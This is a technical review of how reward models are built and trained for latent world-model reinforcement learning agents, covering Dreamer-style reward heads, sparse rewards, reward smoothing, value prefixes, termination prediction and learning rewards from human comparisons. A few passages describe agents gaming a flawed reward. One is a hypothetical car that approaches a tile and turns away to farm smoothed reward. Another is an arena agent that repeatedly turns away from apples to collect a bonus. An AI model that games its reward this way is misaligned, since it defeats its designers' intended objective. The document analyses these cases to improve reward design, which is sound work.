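where i′ is the next step's training information. The change to Dreamer is small. The decoder learns to predict i′ instead of the next observation, while the encoder still takes only the observation. In the tile game, the decoder would have to output the list of visited tiles, which trains the memory to keep that list. The reward head, reading the memory and the latent code, could then use it.

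The resulting agent, Informed Dreamer, learned much faster in some environments but did worse in others, especially ones where the observation flickers on and off. *Reinformed Dreamer*, a 2026 follow-up by Lambrechts, Bolland and colleagues, traced one weakness to the encoder, which must produce codes from which the decoder can predict the extra information i′ but never receives i′ itself. If the observation reveals nothing about i′, the decoder can only learn an average. The paper notes that this doesn't harm reward prediction, because planning needs only the average reward. To address the weakness, it adds a second encoder that receives i′ during training and guides the ordinary one through their shared prior. Reinformed Dreamer matched or outperformed the earlier agents across three groups of partially observable tasks.

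### Experiments on the inputs

The racing experiment, in which adding h to z improved the driving, compared inputs for a controller, not a reward model. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that h helps because it contains a prediction of what comes next, which lets the car prepare for a bend. A reward model that scores what has just happened doesn't have to prepare for anything. PlaNet's finding that planning needs both a random and a deterministic path also concerns a different component, the dynamics model.

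In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) tested the reward head's inputs directly. They trained a recurrent state-space model on 872 LunarLander episodes flown by people, with 256 numbers in h and 16 in z. They then retrained it, changing only the reward head so that it took only z as input. A planner used each world model to land the craft. The table gives the planner's average return at the best point in training (smoothed over seven checkpoints) and over the last ten checkpoints.

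| Graphics card | Reward head reads | Best return | Final return |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | h and z | 168.0 | 157.6 |
| RTX 5090 | z | 143.0 | 124.1 |
| RTX 3080 | h and z | 99.0 | −31.9 |
| RTX 3080 | z | 107.7 | 15.1 |

Removing h lowered the return on the first graphics card. On the second, both versions collapsed late in training, and the head without h did slightly better. All four runs used the same random seed, and switching graphics cards changed the ordinary head's best return by 69 points, far more than removing h did. This is weak evidence that h helps, and the game's observations already include the lander's position, speed and angle. Smolyanskiy and Shock did not test a head that reads h alone.

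The game's reward rule suggests what h might contribute. On an ordinary step, the reward is the change in a score that rises as the lander gets closer to the pad, slower and more upright, minus a penalty for fuel use. The present observation gives only the score after the change, so h might help by carrying information about the score before it. When Smolyanskiy and Shock trained separate networks to predict the reward, the current observation and action explained 29 per cent of its variance. Adding the next observation and leaving out the final step of each episode raised this to 97 per cent, although it is unclear how much each change contributed. In Reacher, a simulated arm that moves to a target, the current observation and action explained 99.98 per cent. This test takes little compute, and an engineer can run it on the recorded data before deciding what the head should read.

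There is also an argument for leaving h out. A new observation corrects z immediately but affects h only later, through the z that the recurrent network takes in, so a head that reads h may pick up old errors. Smolyanskiy and Shock tested whether this was why planning collapsed on the RTX 3080. Returns fell just as steadily without h, so this wasn't the reason, or at least not the whole reason. One likely explanation is that, in imagined futures, the world model draws z from a prior that it computes from h, so errors in h reach the head anyway.

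### What the sensors never recorded

No choice of input helps if the relevant fact never reached the sensors. In LunarLander, the crash penalty and the landing bonus depend on internal flags that the observation leaves out, so the agent has to infer them from the lander's motion. On a real robot there may be nothing to infer them from. (An agent that can interfere with its own sensors raises a separate problem, which comes later.)

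*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tests this with a robot arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate. A classifier on the latent state judged whether the wax was overheating, much as a reward model would. A safety policy trained in the world model was supposed to lift the pan in time. With an ordinary camera and a thermal camera, the arm lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With only the ordinary camera, it failed to lift the pan in 85 per cent of trials.

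Accuracy alone would have given little sign that the ordinary camera was a poor guide to safety. A simple classifier on that camera's encoded images was right 87 per cent of the time, largely because most frames were safe. When Kim and colleagues weighted safe and unsafe frames equally, its accuracy fell to 63 per cent. They also estimated that the ordinary camera removed 22 per cent of the uncertainty about safety and the thermal camera 80 per cent. Checks like these would suit any reward model whose important events are rare.

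In the other task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either full of rice or empty. A spill was easy to see on camera once it had happened, so a reward model would have scored recorded frames almost perfectly. Predicting a spill was much harder, because the camera images didn't show whether the bottle was full. For more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the camera-only model predicted less than a 20 per cent chance of one. With a touch sensor on the finger, this happened only once in 50 trials.

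Using extra sensors during training helped with the wax. Kim and colleagues trained a world model that took in only ordinary images but had to reconstruct both those and the thermal images, much as Informed Dreamer's decoder predicts extra information. The arm then lifted the pan in every trial. It had learned that lifting prevents overheating, but the encoded images contained no more information about the current temperature than before, so it lifted the pan earlier than necessary and at widely varying temperatures.

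For the rice, they made the controller more cautious, using 50 recorded spills to set the level of predicted risk at which it would stop. Both versions then spilled in 14 per cent of trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the version with the touch sensor completed the movement 60 per cent of the time and the camera-only version 18 per cent. A cautious threshold can make up for a missing sensor, but here it also stopped the camera-only robot from completing most of the safe movements.

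### Training on posterior states, scoring prior states

Dreamer's reward head learns from posterior states and then scores prior states. The model in *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026) does the same when it chooses actions.

Smolyanskiy and Shock measured the gap at recorded crashes, where the true reward is −100. Their reward head predicted about −80 from the posterior state. When the world model imagined the same crash 25 steps ahead, the head predicted only −7 to −10, and this happened in every run. Crashes therefore had little effect on the planner's choices, which depended mostly on the small per-step rewards that favour slow, straight descents.

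Part of this gap could appear even if the model forecasts well. If one in ten similar approaches ends in a crash, a forecast of about −10 is correct on average but too high for the approaches that crash. But LunarLander's observations describe the lander's motion so fully that a good model should predict many crashes.

The planner can add to the error by using the prior's mean instead of samples from it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a code of 1 means a crash and 0 a safe landing, that the prior gives the crash a 30 per cent chance, and that the head predicts −100 for any code above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. If the planner draws many codes and averages the predicted rewards, it gets about −30, which is the correct expected reward. If it feeds in the average code, 0.3, it gets 0, which leaves out the risk of a crash. Smolyanskiy and Shock define their imagined transition with the prior's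 mean, so this may explain some of the missing penalty. Sampling avoids the problem but takes more computation or gives noisier scores.

A world model can also produce states that would never occur in reality. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) illustrates this with a game in which a ship shoots at targets and hitting the bullseye gives a reward of 20. The dynamics model predicts each pixel from a surrounding patch that is too small to include an approaching bullet, so it produces a garbled picture of the explosion. The real game never shows that picture, so no recording includes a reward for it, and even a reward function that is perfect on real states could assign it any value. For planning, the best value is 20, because the garbled picture stands for a hit on the bullseye.

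Talvitie's remedy is to run the model alongside the real environment with the same actions and compare the rewards. If s is the real state at each step and ŝ the imagined one, the error in the estimated value over T steps is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\, \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|R(s_t, a_t) - \hat R(\hat s_t, a_t)\bigr|$$

This bound lets the imagined states be wrong as long as their rewards are right. Talvitie proves it for deterministic environments and for action sequences chosen without looking at the state. In his experiments, training the reward model on imagined states greatly improved planning with flawed models. *Learning Latent State Spaces for Planning through Reward Prediction* also trains on rewards several steps ahead, so its reward model learns from the kind of state it will later score.

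The method is riskier when outcomes depend heavily on chance. For example, if the recorded car turned left and the imagined car turned right, the recorded reward is the wrong label for the imagined state. Short imagined runs reduce this problem because the imagined future has less time to diverge from the recorded one.

### Drift and retraining

The record of visited tiles also shows how an error in h can persist. Suppose the world model predicts that the car is slightly off its true path and marks a tile as visited when the car missed it. A later real frame could correct the car's position but not the record, because visited and unvisited tiles look the same. In imagination there are no real frames, and each new h builds on the last, so errors can build up. Over a fixed number of steps, Subramanian and colleagues' bound adds a reward error and a dynamics error for every step. A shorter horizon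 reduces this build-up but makes the agent rely more on its value function.

A reward model that reads the latent state also depends on one particular world model. Retraining the world model with a different random seed can produce a latent state that is just as informative but arranges its numbers differently, which would make the old reward model's predictions meaningless. Joint training avoids this because the reward model keeps adjusting as the latent state changes. A reward model trained separately needs refitting after every substantial update to the encoder or the memory. Refitting is easy if the engineer has kept the original images, actions and reward labels in sequence, since the new world model can process the recordings again. If only the old latent states remain, the labels can't be reused to fit a reward model to the new world model.

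## Fitting the reward model to recorded rewards

When the recordings contain a reward for every step, fitting the reward model is ordinary supervised learning. Each training example pairs a latent state with the recorded reward r. The obvious loss is half the squared error of the predicted reward r̂, ½(r̂ − r)², but it works badly when rewards are rare or differ by orders of magnitude.

### Rewards of very different sizes

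Suppose a game gives a reward of 1 for a coin and 1,000 for finishing a level, and an untrained model predicts 0 for both. If the loss is half the squared error, it is 0.5 on the coin and 500,000 on the finish. The gradient on the prediction equals the error, so the finish changes the network a thousand times as strongly as the coin does. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues warn in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025) that training on large targets with squared error can diverge. The usual remedies also have drawbacks. Absolute error limits the gradient but can stall learning, and rescaling rewards by their running average and spread keeps changing the target for the same reward.

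DreamerV3 compresses large numbers with a function called symlog, and symexp reverses it:

$$\mathrm{symlog}(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\ln(|x|+1) \qquad \mathrm{symexp}(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\,(e^{|x|}-1)$$

On this scale, the reward is 0.69 for the coin and 6.91 for the finish. A network could be trained to predict the compressed reward with squared error, but Hafner and colleagues use the symexp two-hot loss for noisy targets such as rewards. The reward head assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of bins and predicts the average of the bin positions, weighted by those probabilities. The positions are the symexp of evenly spaced numbers, so they are close together near zero and farther apart away from it.

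For illustration, take the bins at symexp(2) = 6.39 and symexp(3) = 19.09. A recorded reward of 10 falls between them, and the training target splits the weight according to distance:

$$w_{19.09} = \frac{10 - 6.39}{19.09 - 6.39} \approx 0.284 \qquad w_{6.39} \approx 0.716$$

For a reward of 10, the target puts a weight of 0.716 on the bin at 6.39 and 0.284 on the bin at 19.09, so that their weighted average is 10. Only these two bins are "hot"; all others get zero. The loss is the cross-entropy between the target weights and the predicted probabilities. Its gradient on each bin's raw score is the predicted probability minus the target weight, so its size can't exceed 1, whether the reward is 10 or 10 million.

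Real bins are finer. The 2023 version of DreamerV3 has 255, which puts the neighbours of 10 at about 9.6 and 11.4. The 2023 and 2025 versions also turn probabilities into a reward differently. In 2023, Hafner and colleagues averaged the bins on the compressed scale and then applied symexp. In 2025 they applied symexp to the bins first and then averaged. The two agree when the reward is certain, but not when it is uncertain. Take a state with a 10 per cent chance of a crash that costs 100 and no reward otherwise, and suppose the head has learned those odds exactly:

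| Version | Calculation | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | symexp(0.1 × −4.615) | −0.59 |
| 2025 | 0.1 × −100 | −10 |

The 2025 version gives the true expected reward, which is what a planner needs. The 2023 version almost ignores the crash. (One passage of the 2025 paper still describes the reward loss as squared error on the symlog scale, which would have the same bias, but the detailed account of the losses gives the two-hot version.)

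The 2025 version's outermost bins lie at about ±485 million, so a stray probability of one in a million on the top bin adds 485 to the prediction. An engineer who knows how large the rewards get can use bins that cover a narrower range. For LunarLander's crashes and landings, ±symexp(5), or about ±147, would be enough. Hafner and colleagues also initialize the head's output weights to zero, because large random predictions at the start delayed learning.

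### Rewards that hardly ever come

Rescaling helps little when a reward appears only once in a thousand steps. Suppose a 1,000-step episode contains a single reward of 10. A model that always predicts zero has a mean squared error of only 0.1, while a model that predicts the 10 one step late has an error of 0.2, because it is wrong on two steps instead of one. Yet the late model would guide a planner almost perfectly, and the model that always predicts zero would give every plan the same score.

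*DreamSmooth* (2023) found this failure in DreamerV3, even with its two-hot reward head. The reward model missed many of the sparse rewards in tasks including a robot arm doing chores at a desk, a robotic hand turning a block and an earth-moving machine. These misses also distort the value function, which in the 2023 version of DreamerV3 learned only from predicted rewards. The 2025 version also trains the value function on recorded rewards, with a weight of 0.3, to help where rewards are hard to predict.

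A larger reward network made little difference in *DreamSmooth*'s experiments. More frequent sampling of recordings with sparse rewards did help, though less than the smoothing described below. Raising the weight of the whole reward loss, as HarmonyDream does, does not change the balance between rewarded and unrewarded steps within that loss.

Reweighting the steps is a direct way to change that balance. In *CyberWorld*, Masukawa, Yun and colleagues (2026) trained a Dreamer-style agent to defend a simulated computer network by placing decoy machines. Most of its reward comes from rare events, such as an attacker falling for a decoy or the defender exceeding its decoy budget. In each training batch, steps whose reward has an absolute value of at least 50 share half the total weight, and all other steps share the other half. If four of the 256 steps in a batch have such a reward, each counts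 63 times as much as an ordinary step.

Giving rewarded steps more weight makes rare events harder to miss, but it also distorts the predicted odds. Suppose that one in 64 visits to a state leads to a reward of 100. The correct prediction is about 1.6. If rewarded steps count 63 times as much, the two outcomes carry equal weight and the head learns to predict 50. A planner would then strongly favor a state that rarely leads to a reward. The engineer can undo the distortion by dividing the predicted odds by 63, or limit it by using milder weights. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (2025) weights whole episodes by the inverse square root of how common their total reward is. If one episode in 100 succeeds, a success counts about 10 times as much as a failure, rather than the 99 times needed to balance them fully. All of Masukawa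 and colleagues' world-model agents used the balanced loss, so their main comparisons do not show how much it contributed.

### Smoothing the recorded rewards

*DreamSmooth* leaves the network alone and changes the labels. Before training, it spreads each recorded reward over neighbouring steps:

$$\tilde r_t = \sum_{i=-L}^{L} f_i\, r_{t+i} \qquad \text{with} \qquad \sum_i f_i = 1$$

The weights f can be equal across a window (uniform smoothing) or fall off in a bell curve, with f proportional to exp(−i²/2σ²) (Gaussian smoothing). A third option, the exponential moving average, uses only the present and the past:

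$$\tilde r_t = \alpha\, \tilde r_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\, r_t$$

Here a larger α means more smoothing. *DreamSmooth* gives α opposite meanings in its formula and its line of code, so it is worth checking which one an implementation follows.

The table shows a single reward of 10 spread with a five-step uniform window, a Gaussian with σ = 1, and an average with α = 0.5. These settings are only for illustration.

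| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gaussian | 0 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 2.42 | 3.99 | 2.42 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Moving average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 0.31 |

With the recorded labels, predicting zero gives a total squared error of 100, and predicting the reward one step late gives 200. With the uniform labels, predicting zero gives 20 and predicting those labels one step late gives 8, so a roughly timed prediction has a lower loss than predicting zero.

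On long tasks with sparse rewards, smoothing sped up learning and improved final performance. It did not reduce performance on the DeepMind Control Suite or Atari, where DreamerV3 already did well. Smoothing hurt performance in Crafter, where the model predicted more rewards that never came. These false positives can outweigh the benefit of missing fewer real rewards. Crafter rewards an achievement only the first time in each episode, so the steps around a reward can look much like steps without one.

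The choice of window matters for a similar reason. A uniform or Gaussian window assigns reward to steps 3 and 4, before the event has happened. If the car nearly always reached the tile from there in the recordings, the reward model learns to reward the approach. A planner could then repeatedly collect 4 points by driving towards the tile and turning away. The moving average removes this incentive by assigning reward only after the event, but the reward model then needs a memory state that records what just happened.

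The last step of an episode also needs care, since crashes and landings happen there. If the final reward is 10 and the moving average stops when the episode ends, half the reward is lost. With the uniform window, counting rewards after the end as zero leaves a total of 6, while repeating the final reward gives 12. Comparing the sum of the labels before and after smoothing reveals the mistake, and rescaling the smoothed labels corrects it.

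### Predicting a sum instead of a moment

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, approached the timing problem from the other side. Their agent, EfficientZero, is a version of MuZero that learns from about two hours of play per game. In their example from Pong, a player stands still while the ball approaches. It is easy to predict that the player will lose the point, but hard to predict on exactly which frame. MuZero's search doesn't need the frame. It values an action by a sum,

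$$Q(s_0, a_0) = \left[\hat r_0 + \gamma \hat r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} \hat r_{k-1}\right] + \gamma^k\, \hat v(s_k)$$

with steps counted from the present one. EfficientZero therefore predicts the whole bracket at once, which Ye and colleagues call the value prefix. A recurrent network reads the imagined states in order and outputs the sum of rewards so far. Since the recordings supply the correct sum at every step, the network gets a training target at every step too. During search, it starts a new sum every five steps, because it trained on sequences of that length.

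Ye and colleagues compared predicting each reward separately with predicting the value prefix, using 100,000 steps recorded from a half-trained Pong agent. Separate predictions had the lower error on the training data, but the value prefix had a much lower error on held-out data when the model ran five steps ahead, so the separate predictions had overfitted. Removing the value prefix from the full agent also lowered its scores across 26 Atari games.

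| | With value prefix | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over games | 1.943 | 1.482 |
| Median over games | 1.090 | 0.552 |
| Pong | 20.1 | 16.8 |
| Qbert | 13,782 | 6,360 |
| Crazy Climber | 83,940 | 106,090 |

Ye and colleagues explain that the value prefix matters in games with sparse rewards, such as Pong, and less where rewards are dense, as in Qbert. Their own scores fit this poorly. Pong lost about 3 points on a scale that runs from −21 to 21, while Qbert lost more than half its score. The average benefit is clear, but its cause is less so. They also found that the prefix seemed to help mainly early in training. (A successor, *EfficientZero V2* (2024), has since reached a mean of 2.428 and a median of 1.286.)

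A small calculation shows what smoothing and the value prefix have in common. Suppose a reward is certain to arrive within the next ten steps, with each step equally likely, and compare the best possible prediction with predicting zero:

| What the model predicts | Share of squared error removed |
|---|---|
| Reward at each step | 10% |
| Reward smoothed over five steps | 42% |
| Sum of rewards so far | 70% |

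A perfectly fitted model would predict the same expected total in all three cases. But with limited data, a pattern that explains 10 per cent of the error is much easier to miss than one that explains 70 per cent.

Smoothing is simpler than the value prefix because it works with any reward head and any planner. The value prefix needs a recurrent head, and a method that needs separate rewards has to subtract each sum from the next. But the value prefix keeps the recorded total intact and lets the head correct an earlier estimate. If the imagined car approaches a tile and then turns away, the recurrent head can use the later states to lower its estimate, whereas a head that scores one state at a time cannot revise a reward it has already predicted. Dreamer 4 also trains across several steps, by predicting rewards up to eight steps ahead.

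### Predicting when the episode ends

A world model also has to predict when an episode ends, because no reward can follow. DreamerV3 has a second head that reads h and z and predicts a flag c, which is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. The flag appears in the return that trains the value function:

$$R_t^\lambda = r_t + \gamma c_t \left[(1-\lambda)\, v(s_{t+1}) + \lambda R_{t+1}^\lambda\right]$$

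The part in square brackets estimates the future return, with λ setting the mix between the value function's estimate and a longer imagined sum. An error in c changes the return by γ times the error times this estimate, exactly as a reward error of that size would. If the estimate is 50 and the head predicts a 50 per cent chance that the episode continues after a fatal crash, the return for the crash is about 25 points too high, even if its predicted reward is correct.

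Small errors also build up, because the predicted flags are multiplied together. If the head predicts 0.99 on every step of an episode that never ends, a discount factor of 0.997 effectively becomes 0.987, and the agent looks about 77 steps ahead instead of 333. When rewards are mostly positive, missing an ending makes dangerous states look too valuable. When every step gives a reward of −1, a falsely predicted ending looks better than continuing, and a planner may seek it out.

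Some agents use the prediction more abruptly. In *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024), the imagined run stops as soon as the model predicts an ending, so one false alarm removes every later reward. Smolyanskiy and Shock put the probability of an ending straight into their LunarLander planner's score:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{25} \gamma^{k-1}\left(0.2\,\hat r_{t+k} - 2.5\,\hat p^{\,\text{end}}_{t+k}\right)$$

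In this planner, a predicted termination probability of 1 lowers a plan's score as much as a predicted reward of −12.5. That penalty is larger than the −7 to −10 the reward head predicts for a crash imagined 25 steps ahead, so the termination predictor can matter more than the reward model. The termination predictor also lowers the score of a safe landing, because landing ends the episode too.

Each episode has at most one ending, so endings are as rare as sparse rewards and create the same imbalance in the data. Their labels also need checking, because a recording may stop at a time limit rather than a true ending. Labelling that cutoff as an ending teaches the model that ordinary states can end an episode.

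### Checking the fit

Low average error is weak evidence that a reward model is good, because a model that always predicts zero can achieve it too. Better checks on recorded data can't guarantee good planning either. Smolyanskiy and Shock screened 108 statistics computed without running the planner, and none reliably predicted which world models would fail in use. In 10 of 12 later runs, the error in imagined total reward kept falling during training, though the planner got much worse in some of those runs. The checks are still worth running because they take little compute and can rule out a bad reward model early.

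One way to check a reward model is to measure its recall on rare rewards, which is the share of real events that it predicts. The test should use whole held-out episodes, because neighbouring steps of one episode are nearly identical, and it should allow predictions to be a few steps early or late. For a smoothed model, the engineer should add up the predictions around each event, because no single prediction will reach the full reward of 10. Predictions of episode endings need the same test. Running the test on states inferred from real frames, and again on states imagined several steps ahead, helps to separate errors in the reward head from errors in the forecast.

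Another check is calibration by reward size: among steps where the model predicts about 8, the recorded rewards should average about 8. The groups have to follow the predicted reward. Grouping by the recorded reward would make even an ideal model look too cautious, because it can't know in advance which risky approaches will end in a crash. These made-up results come from 10,000 steps:

| Predicted reward | Steps | Average predicted | Average recorded |
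|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 9,900 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 1 to 5 | 70 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Above 5 | 30 | 8.0 | 4.1 |

The totals nearly agree, at 931 predicted and 920 recorded, but the model predicts about twice the real reward in the states that a planner will look for. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) explains why this kind of error matters more than random noise. It proves that independent reward noise with an average of zero leaves the direction of policy learning correct on average, and that more imagined runs reduce the noise's effect. A systematic bias can remain however many runs are used. A trained reward model's errors are closer to bias, because the model gives the same state the same wrong score every time.

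False positives need particular attention when the reward model only predicts success or failure. *WMPO* (2025) trains such a model on short video clips, with equal numbers of positive and negative examples in each batch, and chooses the success threshold on validation data. An imagined attempt counts as a success if any of its clips passes the threshold. If each clip had an independent 1 per cent chance of a false positive, a failed attempt of 50 clips would count as a success about 39 per cent of the time, so the threshold has to keep false positives rare across whole attempts, not just single clips.

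*Rollback* (2026) tests this directly on a robot task called Block Extraction, by replaying the actions of eight failed real attempts in the world model, five times each. The reward model classified none of the 40 replays as successes. This is encouraging, but eight different failures is a small sample: a reward model that misclassified 30 per cent of failed attempts would still have about a 6 per cent chance of getting all eight right. A reward model that classified every attempt as a failure would also pass the test, so the engineer should replay successful attempts too.

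## Fitting the reward model to human judgements of imagined clips

When nobody can write a reward rule, the recordings contain no rewards to fit. People can still watch an agent and judge how well it is doing, and a world model lets them watch crashes that nobody would stage with a real car. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a world model on recordings that contain observations and actions but no rewards.
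2. Generate imagined clips with it, and store the latent state and action at every step.
3. Decode the clips into video and show them to a person.
4. Collect labels. A label can be a class for each step, a curve drawn along the clip or a choice between two clips.
5. Fit the reward model to the stored latent states, with the labels as targets.

The person sees the imagined clips as images, but the reward model takes the underlying latent states as input, so planning needs no decoding. Training the reward model on imagined states also avoids a mismatch in Dreamer, which trains its reward model on posterior states but uses it to score prior ones.

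Latent states can also reduce the number of labels needed. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) first trained a representation of states and actions on a prediction task that needs no labels, then built the reward model on top of it. On three simulated walking and running tasks, their method performed as well with 50 human-style comparisons as existing methods did with 500.

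### Learning a reward from comparisons

Most people can say which of two clips is better more easily than they can give each a consistent score. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects such choices to rewards. Add up the predicted rewards in clip A and in clip B, and call the totals R_A and R_B. The predicted probability that the person prefers A is

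$$p = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

The label μ is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if they chose B and 0.5 if they had no preference. Training minimises the cross-entropy

$$-\left[\mu \log p + (1-\mu)\log(1-p)\right]$$

Suppose the car takes a bend properly in clip A and cuts across the grass in clip B, and the untrained reward model gives them total rewards of 2 and 3. It predicts a probability of 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27 that the person prefers A. The person chooses A, so the loss is −ln 0.27 ≈ 1.31. The gradient on the difference between the totals is p − μ ≈ 0.27 − 1 = −0.73, so gradient descent raises the rewards in A and lowers those in B. If training brings the totals to 4 and 1, the probability rises to 0.95 and the loss falls to 0.05.

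Every step in a clip receives the same gradient, so a single comparison doesn't identify which moment the person disliked. The reward model learns to distinguish grass from road only after many comparisons in which the losing clips contain grass and the winning ones contain road.

Comparisons also don't determine the reward's zero point. If the clips have the same length, adding the same constant to every step changes both totals equally. The constant doesn't affect a planner that compares plans of equal length. But if episodes can end early, a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours ending them, so the engineer has to set the constant some other way.

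The label also determines how far apart the totals should be. For a label of 0.75, the loss is lowest when they differ by ln 3 ≈ 1.10. For a label of 1, no finite difference minimizes the loss, so training keeps pushing the totals apart, though ever more weakly. This matters when some labels concern safety.

### Searching for clips worth labelling

Clips of random imagined driving contain few informative events. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, which searches the world model for more useful clips. Its reward model classifies each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and each class has a fixed reward. In CarRacing, the reward is 10 for reaching a new patch of road, −1 for leaving the road and 0 for anything else. The predicted reward is the average of these values, weighted by the probability of each class.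 These values favour bold driving, since a step that is 90 per cent likely to be unsafe and 10 per cent likely to be good scores 0.1, slightly above neutral.

ReQueST trains four classifiers and averages their outputs. In CarRacing they read both z and h. The method then generates four types of clip by adjusting the imagined trajectory until it maximises a score:

| What the clip maximises | Purpose | Typical CarRacing clip |
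|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between the classifiers | Settle uncertain cases | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| Predicted reward | Expose states that score too high | The car drives along the road and takes a turn |
| Negative predicted reward | Collect examples of danger | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
| Distance from clips already labelled | Cover new situations | The car stands still |

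An unrestricted search can produce clips that make no sense to a person. ReQueST therefore maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where J is one of the four scores, p is the probability of the clip τ under the world model and λ is the realism weight. At λ = 0, one imagined state need not follow from the last. At the other extreme, which Reddy and colleagues write as λ = ∞, the dynamics model computes every state after the first.

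The ReQueST experiments covered three domains and used simulated users, which are programs that label each step from the true reward. The first domain was classifying handwritten digits, with training on 5 to 9 and testing on 0 to 4. The second was a flat map with a goal and a trap, where the agent started far from the trap in training and close to it in testing. The third was CarRacing.

On the map, the early reward model extrapolated higher rewards for positions beyond the goal than for the goal. The reward-maximising queries included these positions, the simulated user labelled them neutral, and these labels corrected the error before the agent acted. The final model had few false positives (neutral or unsafe states classified as good) and classified every unsafe state correctly. The agent never entered the trap. Baseline methods that used only states visited in training for their queries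 classified no unsafe states correctly, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time.

This task suits ReQueST unusually well because a state is just a pair of coordinates, the dynamics were written by hand, and a query with λ = 0 could place the agent anywhere, including inside the trap. In CarRacing, λ = 0 produced incomprehensible clips, and λ = ∞ worked best. ReQueST still beat the baselines there, largely because its clips were more varied and showed more driving off the road. Removing the clips with the lowest predicted reward reduced its performance most. On the digits and the map, real examples did at least as well as imagined ones when training and test conditions matched, so ReQueST's advantage in those domains came from the change in conditions between training and test.

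### People drawing reward curves

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested ReQueST with paid human labellers, who, unlike simulated users, can get tired or misread a blurry picture. The agent saw a small arena from its own viewpoint and had to eat three apples, one behind a gate, without falling off the edge.

Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide recordings for the world model. Labelling took only another 10 hours. For each imagined clip, a contractor drew a curve between −1 and 1 to show how well the agent was doing at each moment. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the minimum as soon as the agent came too close to the edge. The first 500 clips came from random actions, and the next 200 maximised or minimised the predicted reward.

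The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent acting at random ate one and fell off in about half its episodes. A standard reinforcement learning agent, trained on the true rewards, ate all three but fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay on. ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training, depending on the size of the arena, and all of them happened while contractors were making the recordings.

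When Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording with a fall and repeated the whole process, the agent was about as safe as before. So the data doesn't always need to include failures, if people can recognise the states that come just before them. Careful contractors walk near the edge often enough for a world model to learn what that looks like, and a labeller can mark it as bad. Rahtz and colleagues point out that this won't work when people can't see the danger coming, as when a robot holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor.

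The agent did much worse with good, unsafe and neutral labels than with curves, and ate barely one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple, so the good class had almost no examples, whereas a curve gives useful values throughout the agent's approach to an apple.

Curves also had a drawback, because the reward model in this study read one decoded frame at a time and had no memory, so it couldn't tell that an apple had just disappeared. Its reward depended on closeness to an apple, so the best policy would have been to stand in front of one forever. Rahtz and colleagues added a bonus of 100 for a high predicted reward followed by a sudden drop, which normally meant that the agent had eaten the apple. The agent sometimes walked up to an apple, turned sharply away, collected the bonus, and turned back to do it again. A reward model that reads h could do without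 this bonus, provided h records that the apple has gone and the labels reward eating it.

The error on held-out curves poorly predicted the agent's performance, so Rahtz and colleagues chose the reward model's settings by running the agent in the real arena, which would defeat the purpose if the arena were dangerous.

### Comparing the planner's own candidates

A planner that searches for good actions already imagines many possible futures. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called MoP-RL that uses these futures as clips. The planner improves a set of action sequences over several rounds, and MoP-RL keeps some from every round so that a person can compare poor early candidates with better late ones. It then fits the reward model to these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss.

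To choose the pairs, MoP-RL estimates how much an answer would teach it. If H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, the expected information gain is

$$H(\text{average prediction}) - \text{average of } H(\text{each prediction})$$

Suppose an ensemble has two reward models, and one gives clip A a 90 per cent chance of winning while the other gives it 10 per cent. Their average prediction is 50 per cent, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but each prediction alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The expected information gain is the difference, 0.53 bits, because the person's answer will help show which model is wrong. If both models predict 50 per cent, the expected gain is zero. The clips may be equally good, and asking about them would waste the person's time.

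Liu and colleagues tested MoP-RL against PEBBLE, a method that learns from comparisons without a dynamics model. Both methods received the same number of comparisons on each task. The exploration runs collected data before reward learning began.

| Task | Method | Exploration runs | Training runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, coordinates | PEBBLE | 150 | 200 | 100% success |
| Maze, coordinates | MoP-RL | 1,000 | 30 | 100% success |
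| Maze, images | PEBBLE | 5,000 | 3,300 | 0% success |
| Maze, images | MoP-RL | 2,000 | 800 | 25% success |
| Robot scratching an itch | PEBBLE | 150 | 100 | Reward −46.1 |
| Robot scratching an itch | MoP-RL | 2,500 | 8 | Reward −26.9 |

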